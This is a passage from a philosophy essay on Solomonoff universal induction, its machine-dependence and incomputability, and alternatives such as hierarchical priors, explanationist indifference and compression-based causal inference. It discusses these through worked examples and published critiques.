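Around 1970 Leonid Levin got round this obstacle by including stuck programs. If a program prints x and then nothing more, its weight counts towards x but not towards x0 or x1. The probabilities of the two continuations may then add up to less than 1, and mathematicians call such an assignment a semi-measure.

M(x) cannot be computed exactly. A procedure can run all programs in parallel and add a program's weight whenever its output is found to begin with x. The total approaches M(x) from below, but there is no way to tell how close it is, so M is only semi-computable. The advantage of allowing semi-computable semi-measures is that a program can list them all, and a suitably weighted mixture of them is also a semi-computable semi-measure. The class therefore contains a member that does nearly as well as every other member.

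The trouble returns with predictions, because a prediction is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and a ratio of two rising numbers can rise or fall. Suppose that after a day of computing, the totals are 0.009 for x1 and 0.010 for x, which makes the chance of a 1 90 per cent. The next day a slow program prints x0, and the total for x rises to 0.030. The chance of a 1 falls to 30 per cent, and another slow program may later raise it again. Sterkenburg proves, by a variant of Putnam's argument, that these predictions are not even semi-computable.

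Anyone who has to act on a prediction must stop the computation at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and some computable sequence makes it fail. If no computable rule decides, nobody can follow the procedure mechanically. Broadening the definition of a method further does not help, because the diagonal argument applies again at every level of computability.

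In 2016 Sterkenburg still thought that Solomonoff's predictor might be the best that any method could do. By the time of *Universal Prediction* (2018), he had found the mismatch between M and its predictions, and he concluded that "Putnam was right" and that no definition yields a universal prediction method.

### A difference of a hundred bits

Suppose that an idealised reasoner could run the predictor anyway. There is a different one for each universal machine, so the reasoner has to choose. The standard reassurance is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. Any universal machine U can imitate another, V, with the help of an emulator, a program of some fixed length c. Put the emulator in front of a program for V and the result is a program for U, so for every string x

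$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c$$

If x has a complexity of a billion bits, an emulator of a few thousand bits hardly matters. But many hypotheses people argue about are much shorter, and each bit of difference doubles or halves a hypothesis's prior probability.

Suppose a lamp has been on every day for 1,000 days. According to one hypothesis, Steady, it will stay on forever. According to another, Freak, it will follow a particular irregular pattern after day 1,000, beginning with a dark day. On a universal machine U, Steady takes 30 bits and Freak takes 101. A second machine, V, reads the first bit of its input. If that bit is 1, V runs the rest as a program for U. If it is 0, V prints the sequence that Freak describes. V can run every program that U can, so it is universal too.

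| Machine | Length of Steady | Length of Freak | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 30 bits | 101 bits | 2⁷¹ to 1 for Steady |
| V | 31 bits | 1 bit | 2³⁰ to 1 for Freak |

Freak is 100 bits shorter on V than on U, so its prior is larger by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The evidence so far does not offset this, because both hypotheses have predicted all 1,000 days perfectly. Someone who reasons with U is practically certain that the lamp will be on tomorrow, while someone who reasons with V is practically certain that it will be off.

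None of this contradicts the invariance theorem. The emulator for U on V is a single bit, and the emulator for V on U has to be at least 100 bits long. Sterkenburg points out that the theorem is reassuring only when two people fix their machines first, since the difference between their measurements then becomes insignificant as they study longer strings. If they start with one particular string, either of them can pick a machine that makes it as simple as they like.

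The example is related to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", an invented word for things that are, roughly, green up to some date and blue afterwards. All the emeralds anyone has seen are grue as well as green. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* applies the puzzle to "gruesome" machines, on which hypotheses like Freak are the simple ones.

### Dominance rather than brevity

If the lamp stays on, V's user will make a badly wrong prediction on day 1,001. But V has the same kind of guarantee as U, and its user does hardly any worse over the whole period. U gives a run of 1,000 lit days a probability of about 2⁻³⁰, so its user loses about 30 bits over those days, most of them early on. V gives the same run a probability of about one half, so its user loses 1 bit over those days and then about 30 bits on day 1,001. That day refutes Freak, and U and V make identical predictions from then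 on, so the totals are about 30 bits for U and 31 for V.

V does so well because it gives every program for U half the weight that U gives it. For each hypothesis, the mixture therefore assigns every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis assigns it. The proof of the guarantee uses only this property, called dominance, so the proof holds whether the heaviest hypothesis is Steady or Freak.

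A representation theorem makes this point general. Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter proved in 2013 that the set of Solomonoff predictors, taken over all universal machines, is the same as the set of mixtures that give every semi-computable semi-measure a positive, computable weight. The description in terms of mixtures does not mention program length. Choosing a universal machine is the same as choosing a prior, and the weights need not follow anything that a person would recognise as simplicity.

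One can even keep the programs and drop the preference for short ones. Suppose the coin whose tosses feed the machine lands on 1 nine times in ten. A program of ten 1s then has a probability of about 35 per cent and a program of three 0s has a probability of 0.1 per cent, so the longer program has about 350 times the weight of the shorter one. According to an extension of the theorem Sterkenburg proved in 2017, this coin yields exactly the same class of predictors as a fair coin, apart from a technical restriction on the machines.

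Sterkenburg uses the theorem against an argument that he finds in Li and Vitányi's textbook on Kolmogorov complexity. According to this argument, a preference for simplicity leads to the truth because Solomonoff's predictors prefer data that they can compress and provably converge to the truth in essentially every case. "Essentially every case" means every case in which the source of the data is effective, or semi-computable. By the representation theorem, Solomonoff's predictors are exactly those that assume an effective source. Sterkenburg writes that "we got out what we put in, after all," since the argument amounts to the claim that predictors that assume an effective source are reliable if the source is effective.

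This view seems right about where the guarantee comes from. Program length does affect the size of the guarantee, and a prior that favours short programs learns quickly when the truth is a short program. But every prior learns quickly when the truth is something it favours. Short programs deserve the extra weight only if we assume that the truth tends to be short on the chosen machine, and that is the assumption a defence of Ockham's razor has to justify.

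Hutter has argued that weights of 2^(−K(h)) are still the best because, up to a constant factor, they are at least as large as any other permitted weights. Sterkenburg replies that one can write every predictor in the class as a mixture whose weights have this property, so the property does not single out any one predictor.

### Neth's dilemma

Critics have therefore objected that the choice of machine is arbitrary and that nobody can compute the predictions. Defenders have replied to both objections.

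Defenders of universal induction answer the charge of arbitrariness by pointing to convergence. According to Hutter and Muchnik (2007), Solomonoff's central result is that M's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 if the process behind the data is computable. This holds for every universal machine, so people who start with different machines should end up agreeing. Defenders respond to incomputability by approximating M, since capping the programs' length and running time lets an ordinary computer calculate the sum.

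Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that defenders cannot rely on both convergence and computable approximations. A capped predictor is computable, so by Putnam's proof there are computable sequences that it will never learn. The uncapped predictors converge, but two people who use different capped ones may disagree forever. Defenders who insist on convergence therefore have a theory that nobody can use, while those who settle for approximations can no longer claim that the choice of machine will eventually stop mattering.

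The dilemma gets worse because, as Sterkenburg observes, every computable predictor counts as a capped version of Solomonoff's on some machine. One can design the machine so that no other predictor fits under the cap. One such "approximation" gives the lamp a 50 per cent chance of being on each day, whatever has happened before, and another always gives it 90 per cent, so no amount of data will make their predictions converge.

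On a fixed machine, a higher cap brings the total closer to M(x). But if the cap rises over time on a computable schedule, the predictor is still computable, and Putnam's construction applies to it.

### How good are the defenders' replies?

Kolmogorov expected that reasonable choices of machine would not differ much. V looks rigged, and most people would refuse to reason with it. They would be right, but the theory does not supply that judgement, since its guarantee covers U and V alike. Attempts to formalize the judgement have not succeeded. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to isolate a version of algorithmic probability that does not depend on the machine, and concluded that the dependence cannot be removed completely. Solomonoff long regarded this dependence as "a serious flaw" and looked for an objective machine. As Sterkenburg recounts, he later accepted the choice of machine as subjective,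 a way to put prior information into the theory.

The appeal to natural machines does have some force when one hypothesis is much shorter than the other. Changing the machine can change the difference in length between two hypotheses by at most the combined length of the two emulators. When two observatories had identical records of a flickering star, the common-cause hypothesis was 980 bits shorter than its rival, so two machines could rank the hypotheses differently only if their emulators totaled more than 980 bits. The hypothesis that the midnight snack was staged was only 20 bits longer than the hypothesis that it was real, so two quite ordinary machines might rank those differently.

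Convergence in the limit is a theorem, with a few exceptions. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends earlier results showing that the predictor fails to converge on particular random sequences. These sequences have a total probability of zero, so they do little to weaken a claim that holds with probability 1.

The more serious problem is that convergence may come too late. V's user was wrong about day 1,001, but we could just as easily build a machine that gives the most weight to a hypothesis on which the pattern breaks on day 1,000,000. For any finite body of data and any continuation of it, some universal machine makes that continuation practically certain. A doctor or a detective has to explain the evidence already available, and knowing that users of different machines will eventually agree, without knowing when, doesn't help them choose an explanation.

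Solomonoff's predictor might still serve as an ideal to approximate. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Philosophers often study norms that no person can satisfy, such as perfect logical consistency, and it makes sense to say that one person comes closer to them than another. Sterkenburg accepts that this is a respectable project but doubts that it gives much guidance here. There are infinitely many Solomonoff predictors to approximate, and every computable approximation loses the universal reliability that recommended them. He thinks little remains beyond the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he suggests that this advice didn't require so much mathematics.

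For the same reason, Rathmanner and Hutter's comparison with perfect play in chess is weaker than it looked. Chess has one set of rules, and a program that comes closer to perfect play wins more games. In universal induction, the target to approximate is different for each machine, and the theory does not rank approximations that use the same amount of computing time.

A more modest result still holds. An equal-weight mixture of 1,000 computable predictors has a total loss at most 10 bits higher than that of the best predictor among them. The mixture is computable if the list of predictors is, and the guarantee doesn't require a measure of simplicity.

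### What becomes of abduction

If the sceptics are right, universal induction can express almost any view about which explanations are good, but it doesn't supply one. Counting bits reproduces a sensible person's verdicts on the untidy kitchen when the bits are counted on a machine that such a person would choose.

Another difficulty is that two whole priors can agree in every prediction and still disagree about what is true, just as relativity and the ether theory do. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin is fair. Bob is certain that something has fixed the first toss and that all later tosses are fair, but he has no idea whether the first toss will be heads or tails. Ann and Bob both give every toss a 50 per cent chance of heads. After the coin lands heads, Ann thinks it was luck and Bob thinks it was bound to happen, but they still make the same predictions about later tosses.

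One can also write each of Solomonoff's predictors as a mixture in many ways, with different weights on the hypotheses. A defender can fix each program's weight by insisting on the list of programs for one particular machine, but then the ranking is as arbitrary as the choice of machine.

Solomonoff might not have minded, since he designed his methods "to bypass the explicit formulation of scientific laws" and admired Carnap's approach for going straight from data to probabilities without considering "explanations". Putnam found it implausible that a rule could lead from observations to the best predictions without a "detour" through theory, and he proposed a method that takes the detour. It keeps a list of hypotheses in the order in which people propose them, and predicts with the earliest one that fits everything seen so far. If anyone proposes the true computable hypothesis, this method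 will eventually settle on it.

Sterkenburg argues in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that the comparison with Carnap is unfair. Putnam's method gets its hypotheses from outside, and a Bayesian whose hypotheses include the true one will also converge on it. If one instead fixes the list of hypotheses in advance as part of the method, Putnam's own proof shows that either the list is not computable or it omits some computable pattern.

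This weakens universal induction's answer to the "best of a bad lot" objection, which was that the pool already contains every computable hypothesis. Any method that a computer can run leaves out some computable hypotheses, so someone still has to think of new ones.

We also still have to choose a prior. Sterkenburg recommends giving up the search for a universal prior and thinking hard about which inductive bias a method has and which it should have. A believer in inference to the best explanation could follow that advice by letting explanatory considerations set the prior, even where they favour the hypothesis with the longer program.

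## The view that priors should follow what a theory says, not how long its code is

Universal induction sets a hypothesis's prior by the length of its program. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* argues that this is the wrong measure. People usually call a theory simpler when it posits fewer entities or has more uniform laws. Those are features of the world as the theory describes it, and program length is at best a rough sign of them. The essay attributes the appeal of program length to the "streetlight effect", named after the person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

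The alternative is to base priors on a theory's claims about the world, including its claims about which facts explain which others. One way of doing this ends up favouring simple hypotheses, although no step in the calculation rewards simplicity.

### Equal shares for theories

Suppose that you are considering two theories and have no reason to favour either. The first allows 10 specific hypotheses and the second allows 1,000. Give each theory half of the probability, and divide each half equally among that theory's hypotheses. The prior of a hypothesis h in theory T is then

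$$P(h)=P(T)\times P(h\mid T)$$

A hypothesis in the first theory gets 1/2 × 1/10, or 1/20. One in the second gets 1/2 × 1/1,000, or 1/2,000. The hypothesis in the first theory is a hundred times more probable only because its theory's probability of 1/2 is divided among fewer hypotheses. Statisticians call a prior assigned this way a hierarchical prior.

Evidence then bears on the theories through their hypotheses, so flexibility counts against a theory only to the extent that it would have allowed other data too. If the data rule out all but one hypothesis in each theory, the first theory keeps a tenth of its share and the second a thousandth, so the odds become 100 to 1 for the first. If one hypothesis in the first theory survives and 100 in the second do, the odds stay even. If all ten of the first theory's hypotheses fail and some of the second's survive, only the second theory remains.

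Henderson, Goodman and colleagues (2010), in *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories*, show the same effect with curves. They gave equal priors to polynomial models of different degrees and spread each model's share evenly over its curves. With only a few data points, the straight-line model was the most probable, because most curves in the higher-degree models miss the points badly. As more points were added, the higher-degree models became more probable. Each model's share need not be spread exactly evenly, as long as it does not heavily favour the curves that happen to fit.

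Program length would also produce part of this preference. Specifying one of 10 hypotheses takes about 3.3 bits and specifying one of 1,000 takes about 10, which gives the same factor of 100. The two approaches differ in how they treat the length of the theory itself. If the second theory's laws took 30 more bits to write down, universal induction would reduce the weight of its hypotheses by a further factor of about a billion, while giving the theories equal shares would not.

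An argument that goes back to Karl Popper seems to rule out any preference for the simpler theory. Every straight line is also a quadratic curve whose squared term is zero. "The curve is a line" therefore entails "the curve is a quadratic", and a statement can never be more probable than something it entails. Van Fraassen similarly objected to inference to the best explanation, arguing that better explanations are more informative and so can be false in more ways.

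Henderson and colleagues answer that a theory is a recipe for generating hypotheses, not merely the set of hypotheses it generates. Suppose the line recipe has a probability of 0.6 and the quadratic recipe 0.4, and the quadratic recipe produces a straight line one time in ten. The probability that the curve is a line is then 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64, and the probability that it is a quadratic, counting lines as quadratics, is 1. So the line recipe can be more probable than the quadratic recipe, even though logic requires the curve to be at least as likely to be a quadratic as a line. Henderson (2022), in *Inference to the Best Explanation, Bayesianism and the problem of logical constraints*, applies the same idea to explanations that cite one cause or several.

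### Which facts explain which

The principle of indifference treats all possibilities as equally likely, so it requires a way of dividing them up. Michael Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* proposes dividing them at the most explanatorily basic level and giving the alternatives at that level equal probabilities. One fact is more basic than another if, for example, it causes the other, or if it is about the parts of something and the other is about the whole.

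Suppose someone drew a marble from a bag that held only red, blue or green ones, then made sure that a lamp was on if the marble was red and off otherwise. Treating the lamp's two states as equally likely gives a probability of 1/2 that it is on, while treating the three colours as equally likely gives 1/3. The second answer seems right, and Huemer's rule explains why. The colour of the marble determined the state of the lamp, so the equal probabilities should be assigned to the colours.

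In a harder case, Sue drove 100 miles in between one and two hours. What is the probability that she took less than an hour and a half? If every duration is equally likely, it is 1/2. If every average speed between 50 and 100 miles an hour is equally likely, it is 2/3, because she had to average more than about 66.7 miles an hour. Huemer chooses 2/3, since her speed explains how long the trip took. But if Sue had to arrive at a fixed time and adjusted her speed to suit, the duration would explain the speed, and the answer would be 1/2. Applying the rule requires knowing what explains what, and the description of a problem may not include that information.

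The rule's most important use is in justifying induction. Suppose a process can produce outcome A or outcome B. If every sequence of outcomes is equally likely, past results say nothing about the next one, just as with a fair coin. Huemer argues that the process has some fixed chance c of producing A, and that this chance explains the outcomes. The equal probabilities therefore belong to the possible values of c. After i trials that all produced A, the probability of another A is

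$$\frac{\int_0^1 c^{\,i+1}\,dc}{\int_0^1 c^{\,i}\,dc}=\frac{i+1}{i+2}$$

This is Laplace's rule, and after 98 A's in a row it gives 99 per cent.

The derivation depends on a view about laws of nature. David Hume's followers hold that laws merely summarise what happens, which makes particular events more basic than chances. Huemer's rule then gives every sequence the same probability, and induction fails. Huemer counts this against the Humean view, though a Humean could equally count it against the rule.

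Laplace's rule also gives zero probability to c being exactly 1, so no amount of evidence could confirm a law that A always happens. Huemer therefore tries giving half of the prior to deterministic laws, split between "always A" and "never A", and spreading the other half over the possible values of c. After 97 A's, "always A" then has a probability of 98 per cent. But after a single A, the next outcome already has an 83 per cent probability of being A, which Huemer finds "scarcely believable". He suggests further divisions that would slow the learning down, but doesn't settle on one.

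Other philosophers have developed the approach. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* cites Nevin Climenhaga on indifference at the explanatorily basic level, and later work by Huemer and David Builes that uses similar reasoning to argue against scepticism. For instance, the hypothesis that you are a brain in a vat is compatible with almost any stream of experiences, so its share of the probability is spread very thinly, and little of it falls on the orderly experiences you actually have.

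### Van Fraassen's bookmaker

Huemer uses explanation to decide how to divide the prior. Van Fraassen thought that a believer in inference to the best explanation would instead have to follow Bayes' rule and then add a bonus for the best explanation. He used a method that David Lewis had devised to argue that this is incoherent.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to have one disease that causes all the symptoms or two diseases that together cause them. A test comes out positive for 60 per cent of patients with the single disease and 40 per cent of those with the pair. The probability of a positive result is therefore 50 per cent, and by Bayes' rule a positive result would raise the probability of the single disease to 60 per cent. But the doctor plans to add a bonus because the single disease is a better explanation, raising its probability to 80 per cent.

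A bookmaker who knows this plan can offer three deals, each at a price that the doctor considers fair at the time:

- Before the test, the doctor sells the bookmaker a ticket for £60. It pays £100 if the patient has the single disease. If the test is negative, they cancel the deal and the doctor returns the money.
- Also before the test, the doctor pays £10 for a ticket that pays £20 if the test is positive.
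- If the test is positive, the doctor pays £80 for a ticket that pays £100 if the patient has the single disease.

If the test is positive, the two £100 tickets cancel out. The doctor loses £20 on their prices but makes £10 on the other ticket. If the test is negative, only the £10 ticket counts, and it is worthless. The doctor loses £10 either way.

The loss comes from valuing the same ticket at £60 under one plan and £80 under another. A doctor who thinks single causes are more plausible can avoid the loss by starting with a probability of about 73 per cent for the single disease. A positive test then raises that probability to 80 per cent under Bayes' rule, with no bonus, and the doctor would never have sold the first ticket for £60. Peter Lipton and Samir Okasha defended inference to the best explanation in this way, arguing that the quality of an explanation is reflected in the prior,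 the likelihood, or both.

Some philosophers defend the bonus itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms replied that a loss in one respect may be worth accepting for a gain in another, and Igor Douven argued that coherence is a property of a whole package of rules for belief and decision. A doctor whose package includes a suitable rule about which bets to accept may avoid a guaranteed loss to the bookmaker.

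### Does explanation still do anything?

Moving explanation into the prior avoids the loss but may leave explanation with little role in inference. The encyclopedia gives the example of a neighbour who thinks explanation has nothing to do with evidence, yet happens to give the best explanation an even higher prior than you do. A high prior therefore doesn't show that someone has taken explanation into account. Weisberg (2009), in *Locating IBE in the bayesian framework*, argues that van Fraassen's objection is a bigger problem for such compromises than people usually think. The problem is clearest for subjectivists, who accept any coherent prior and so cannot fault a doctor who ignores explanation altogether.

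Lange (2020), in *Putting explanation back into "inference to the best explanation"*, objects that the compromise rewards only stand-ins for explanatory quality, the prior and the likelihood, which can both be high where there is no explanation. For example, the streets of Seattle may be likely to be wet on a certain day, and rain may be probable given wet streets, but wet streets do not explain rain. Lange also objects that the compromise may penalise the same explanatory defect in one hypothesis's prior and in another's likelihood.

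Leah Henderson's *Bayesianism and Inference to the Best Explanation* (2014) instead suggests that Bayesians who set their probabilities for their own reasons will favour good explanations anyway. Her main example is the rivalry between Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy.

Seen from the earth, each of the five planets known in antiquity usually drifts eastward against the stars but occasionally stops and moves backward for a while. In Copernicus's system, the earth is also a planet, and planets farther from the sun travel more slowly, so these reversals have to occur. Mars seems to go backward when the earth overtakes it, as a slower car does when you pass it. In Ptolemy's system, a planet goes backward only if its epicycle has a suitable size and speed. Copernicus's explanation comes from the core of his theory, while Ptolemy's relies on auxiliary hypotheses.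 Henderson argues that the likelihood reflects this difference.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in five of the possible settings for a planet's epicycle would make the planet reverse, and that the settings for the five planets are independent. Averaged over all settings, Ptolemy's theory then gives a probability of 1 in 3,125 that all five reverse. If all five are certain to reverse under Copernicus's theory, the evidence favours that theory by 3,125 to 1, with no bonus added for explanatory quality.

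The hierarchical prior also partly answers Lange's second objection. The same small probability, P(h|T), lowers both the prior of a Ptolemaic hypothesis that specifies every epicycle and the likelihood of the general Ptolemaic theory that leaves them open, so the two penalties have a single source. Lange would still say that explanation no longer counts as a reason in its own right. He proposes that we expect a fact to have the kind of explanation we have found for similar facts, so what counts as a good explanation varies from case to case.

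### How people use simplicity

Psychologists have tested whether people treat simplicity as evidence of probability. Lombrozo's *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* describes experiments in which participants explained a patient's symptoms by either one disease or two independent ones, after learning how common each disease was. When the two explanations were equally probable, most participants chose the single disease. Most switched to the pair only when it was ten times more probable. When experimenters stated the probability of each explanation directly, participants chose the more probable one, even if it involved two diseases.

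People also seem to judge an explanation's simplicity by how many causes it leaves unexplained. Suppose a patient is tired and has lost weight. One explanation is insomnia and a poor appetite, with no further cause. Another is that depression caused both the insomnia and the poor appetite. The second explanation involves three causes instead of two, but leaves only one of them unexplained. In experiments with fictional cases like this, participants favoured the explanation with fewer unexplained causes more often than the probabilities warranted. Lombrozo reports no sign that they favoured the one with fewer causes overall. This fits the idea that simplicity depends on an explanation's structure, but it doesn't show that people reason with hierarchical priors.

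In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) asked how simplicity affects people's judgements. In their first study, 233 American adults read about sick aliens whose two symptoms could come from one disease or from two together. Some participants rated how probable each explanation was, and others rated how satisfying it was, both on a scale from 0 to 100. All of them then estimated the priors and likelihoods. On average, they gave the single disease a prior of 33 per cent and the pair 23 per cent. They gave the symptoms a likelihood of 81 per cent under the single disease and 66 per cent under the pair.

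Those estimates accounted for only part of the preference. In a second study, researchers gave another 233 adults the priors and likelihoods as numbers, taken from the first participants' answers. The table shows how many points higher people rated the simpler explanation after the researchers controlled for priors and likelihoods.

| | Rating how probable | Rating how satisfying |
|---|---|---|
| Participants estimated the figures | 27.6 | 27.7 |
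| Participants received the figures | 13.3 | 23.7 |

When people were given the figures, simplicity had half as much effect on their judgements of probability, which suggests that they rely on simplicity when a probability is hard to work out. The figures made little difference to how satisfying they found the simpler explanation, so people may also value simplicity for other reasons, such as ease of understanding.

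The remaining 13 points look much like the bonus van Fraassen condemned, but they may instead reflect a shortcut, since most people cannot apply Bayes' rule in their heads. Either way, the studies describe how people judge explanations and don't establish how they should. An earlier study found that people gave simpler explanations lower likelihoods, and Vrantsidis and Lombrozo traced part of the difference in results to what the wording implied about whether symptoms occur independently.

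### Who decides what counts as a theory?

The hundredfold advantage in the first example depended on sorting 1,010 hypotheses into two theories. If we treat them all as versions of one broad theory and divide the prior equally among them, each gets 1/1,010 and the advantage disappears. It also disappears if we split the larger theory into 100 theories of ten hypotheses each, because all 101 theories are then the same size.

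*Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* acknowledges that it is unclear what counts as a single theory. For example, Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomy could be two theories or two versions of the theory that planets move in circles. The essay conjectures that reasonable ways of dividing up theories would still constrain our conclusions a good deal, but gives no argument for this.

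The history of astronomy gives some reason for doubt. Tycho Brahe proposed that the planets circle the sun while the sun circles a stationary earth. His system implies the same reversals as Copernicus's because the planets move in the same way relative to the earth. Crupi (2023), in *The case of early Copernicanism*, classes it as a minor variant of Ptolemy's because each planet's path around the earth matches a Ptolemaic one. Crupi does not use hierarchical priors, but with them the classification would matter a great deal. With the invented numbers from before, Copernicus leads by 3,125 to 1 if Tycho's system counts as one of the Ptolemaic settings, but Copernicus and Tycho are level at nearly 50 per cent each if it counts as a third theory with an equal share of the prior.

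Henderson and colleagues reply to such worries by comparing whole families of models, such as polynomials and sums of waves, and letting the evidence decide between them. In their simulation, with noisy data from a cubic curve, the evidence favored waves at first and polynomials as the data accumulated. Someone still has to set the highest level and decide how each theory divides its share of the prior probability, though Henderson and colleagues expect the assumptions at the top to be more general and so less demanding. Equal shares are also impossible with infinitely many theories, since any equal share above zero would add up to more than 1. They suggest using shares that shrink as the list of theories goes on, which rewards simplicity directly after all if the list runs from simple to complex.

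Huemer faces a related difficulty, because science sometimes discovers a more basic level. Someone who spreads probability evenly over arrangements of atoms has to start again on learning that atoms have parts. Huemer recommends switching to the probabilities one would have had if one had known of the new possibilities from the start, and accepts that this departs from Bayes' rule. Van Fraassen's bookmaker could not easily exploit the change, since nobody can plan for a theory that no one has thought of.

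### Building the theory into the machine

Defenders of universal induction can reply that they can copy any such prior by choosing a suitable universal machine. A commenter on *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* describes a machine whose programs consist of initial conditions and a causal law, so that short programs correspond to simple causal stories.

Such a machine is easy to design. Suppose that two theories allow 16 and 1,024 hypotheses. If the first bit of the input is 0, the machine runs the rest as an ordinary program. If it is 1, the second bit selects a theory, and the next 4 or 10 bits select one of its hypotheses. Hypotheses in the smaller theory then take 6 bits and those in the larger take 12. The 6-bit difference gives each hypothesis in the smaller theory 64 times the prior weight of one in the larger, the same ratio as if the two theories had equal shares.

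The essay allows that the best method may be universal induction in a language suited to describing what exists. But whoever designs that language decides beforehand which theories get short codes, and considerations about explanation can guide that decision.

One universal machine made it practically certain that the lamp that had been on for 1,000 days would go dark the next day and then follow an irregular pattern. A hierarchical prior treats that pattern as one of an enormous number of irregular patterns, which must divide a single share of the prior probability among them. Someone who prefers the odd machine has to explain why this one pattern should count as a theory of its own. They can't appeal to the length of its program, because the program is short only on a machine built around the pattern.

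## The view that explaining is more than compressing

Some philosophers deny that finding the shortest description of the data amounts to explaining them. They argue that a short description can leave out what causes what, or what exists, and that scientists want more than good predictions. They would still object if everyone settled the dispute over priors by agreeing on one universal machine, or on one way of sorting hypotheses into theories.

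### The flagpole and its shadow

On level ground, the length of a flagpole's shadow depends on the height of the pole and the angle of the sun. A 10-metre pole casts a 17.3-metre shadow when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. You can also calculate the height from the shadow and the angle. But the height explains the shadow, not the other way round. This is a problem for the philosopher Carl Hempel's theory that to explain a fact is to deduce it from laws, because both calculations are deductions from the same law of optics.

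Compression seems to have the same trouble. A program that stores the height and calculates the shadow is about as long as one that stores the shadow and calculates the height. For any two strings x and y,

$$K(x,y)\stackrel{+}{=}K(x)+K(y\mid x^*)\stackrel{+}{=}K(y)+K(x\mid y^*)$$

Here x* is the shortest program for x, and the plus sign means the two sides are equal up to a constant that doesn't depend on the strings. Describing x and then y takes as many bits as describing y and then x.

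Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, bases the difference on what happens when someone intervenes. If you cut two metres off the pole, the shadow gets shorter. If you block the sunlight with a screen, the shadow changes but the pole doesn't.

The best reply on behalf of compression comes from Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*. Draw a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops. Let x₁ to xₙ be descriptions of the things in the graph, and let paⱼ be the descriptions of the direct causes of xⱼ. The graph is acceptable only if

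$$K(x_1,\dots,x_n)\stackrel{+}{=}\sum_{j=1}^{n}K(x_j\mid pa_j^*)$$

A description of how each thing arises from its direct causes must be as short as any description of the whole. Equivalently, once you know a thing's direct causes, only its effects can give you more information about it.

Suppose someone measures the sun's angle and the length of one pole's shadow at 1,000 random moments, and each angle takes 8 bits to record. If the height and the angle cause the shadow, the sum is about 10 bits for the height, 8,000 for the angles and almost nothing for the shadows, which follow from the other two. No description of the data is much shorter, so the graph passes. If the shadow and the angle are instead unrelated causes of the height, the sum includes 8,000 bits for the angles and about 8,000 more for the shadows. The graph fails because this is nearly twice the length of the shortest description.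 Woodward describes the same flaw without counting bits. The shadow and the angle would have to vary together all day, with no causal connection between them, in exactly the way that kept the height constant.

But the graph fails only because it has no arrow between the angle and the shadow. Adding an arrow from the angle to the shadow brings the sum back down to about 8,010 bits, so the graph passes even though it still makes the shadow a cause of the height. Any graph with an arrow between every pair passes, so the condition can never determine the causal direction between just two strings. Woodward avoids this problem by allowing only two candidate graphs. With more candidates, he would also have to assume that quantities are never independent merely because several causal influences cancel out.

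To find the direction between two variables, Janzing and Schölkopf add a principle about mechanisms. If X causes Y, the shortest description of their joint probabilities should consist of two separate parts, one for how X is distributed and one for how Y depends on X:

$$K(P(X,Y))\stackrel{+}{=}K(P(X))+K(P(Y\mid X))$$

Their example is a machine with a switch that is up half the time. The machine's temperature follows one bell curve when the switch is up and another, of the same width, when it is down. Describing this takes three numbers (the midpoint between the two curves, the distance between them and their width), or 60 bits at 20 bits each. Now suppose instead that the temperature caused the position of the switch. The distribution of temperatures has two humps, and describing it takes all three numbers. The chance that the switch is up rises with temperature along an S-shaped curve,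 whose midpoint and steepness take another 40 bits to state separately. But both can be calculated from the first three numbers, so those 40 bits are redundant, which counts against the hypothesis that temperature causes the switch's position. If the S-shaped curve were an independent mechanism, it would be a remarkable coincidence that it had exactly the midpoint and steepness needed to produce two clean bell curves.

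This reply rests on several assumptions:

- Each thing results from its direct causes and some further input of its own, by way of a short program, and these further inputs are independent of one another.
- The graph includes every relevant causal link, so no hidden common cause is at work.
- The investigator has said what counts as background. The genomes of two strangers have a great deal in common because both are human, and without that background the condition would point to a closer connection.
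- The strings are complex enough for the constants not to matter. Two people who both write down the first 1,000 binary digits of pi need not have conferred, because a short program prints them.

Practical methods use computable substitutes for K. Woodward describes methods that look for the causal direction in which the unexplained noise is independent of the supposed cause. On many data sets where researchers know the direction, these methods get it right 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. One of them correctly infers from German weather data that altitude affects rainfall and not the reverse.

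So compression can reveal causal direction, but only with an added assumption about causes. Janzing and Schölkopf treat the independence of mechanisms as a first principle, and it does not follow from the theory of program length. Laws alone do not determine the direction either, because it also depends on which quantities are held fixed. Woodward points out that a gas obeys the same law in a sealed rigid container, where temperature and volume cause the pressure, and under a weighted piston, where temperature and pressure cause the volume.

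Elliott and Lange (2021), in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, add that independence is at most evidence of causal direction. Suppose someone blew up flagpoles over the course of a day and, by coincidence, the heights of the poles we observed were correlated with the angle of the sun. Shadows still wouldn't cause heights. This seems right, and Woodward does not claim to say what causal direction consists in. But a predictor can learn the direction without an account of what it consists in. If the data include enough episodes of people sawing poles and holding up screens, programs that reverse the causal direction will predict badly and lose their weight.

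### One program, two worlds

An instrumentalist only wants a theory to predict observations correctly, while a realist also wants to know what exists. Universal induction seems to suit instrumentalists, since a program consists of instructions like adding 1 to a register, with no reference to electrons. Even an equation needs interpreting. "Force equals mass times acceleration" and "voltage equals current times resistance" both multiply two numbers, and you can't tell from the multiplication alone which one is about force.

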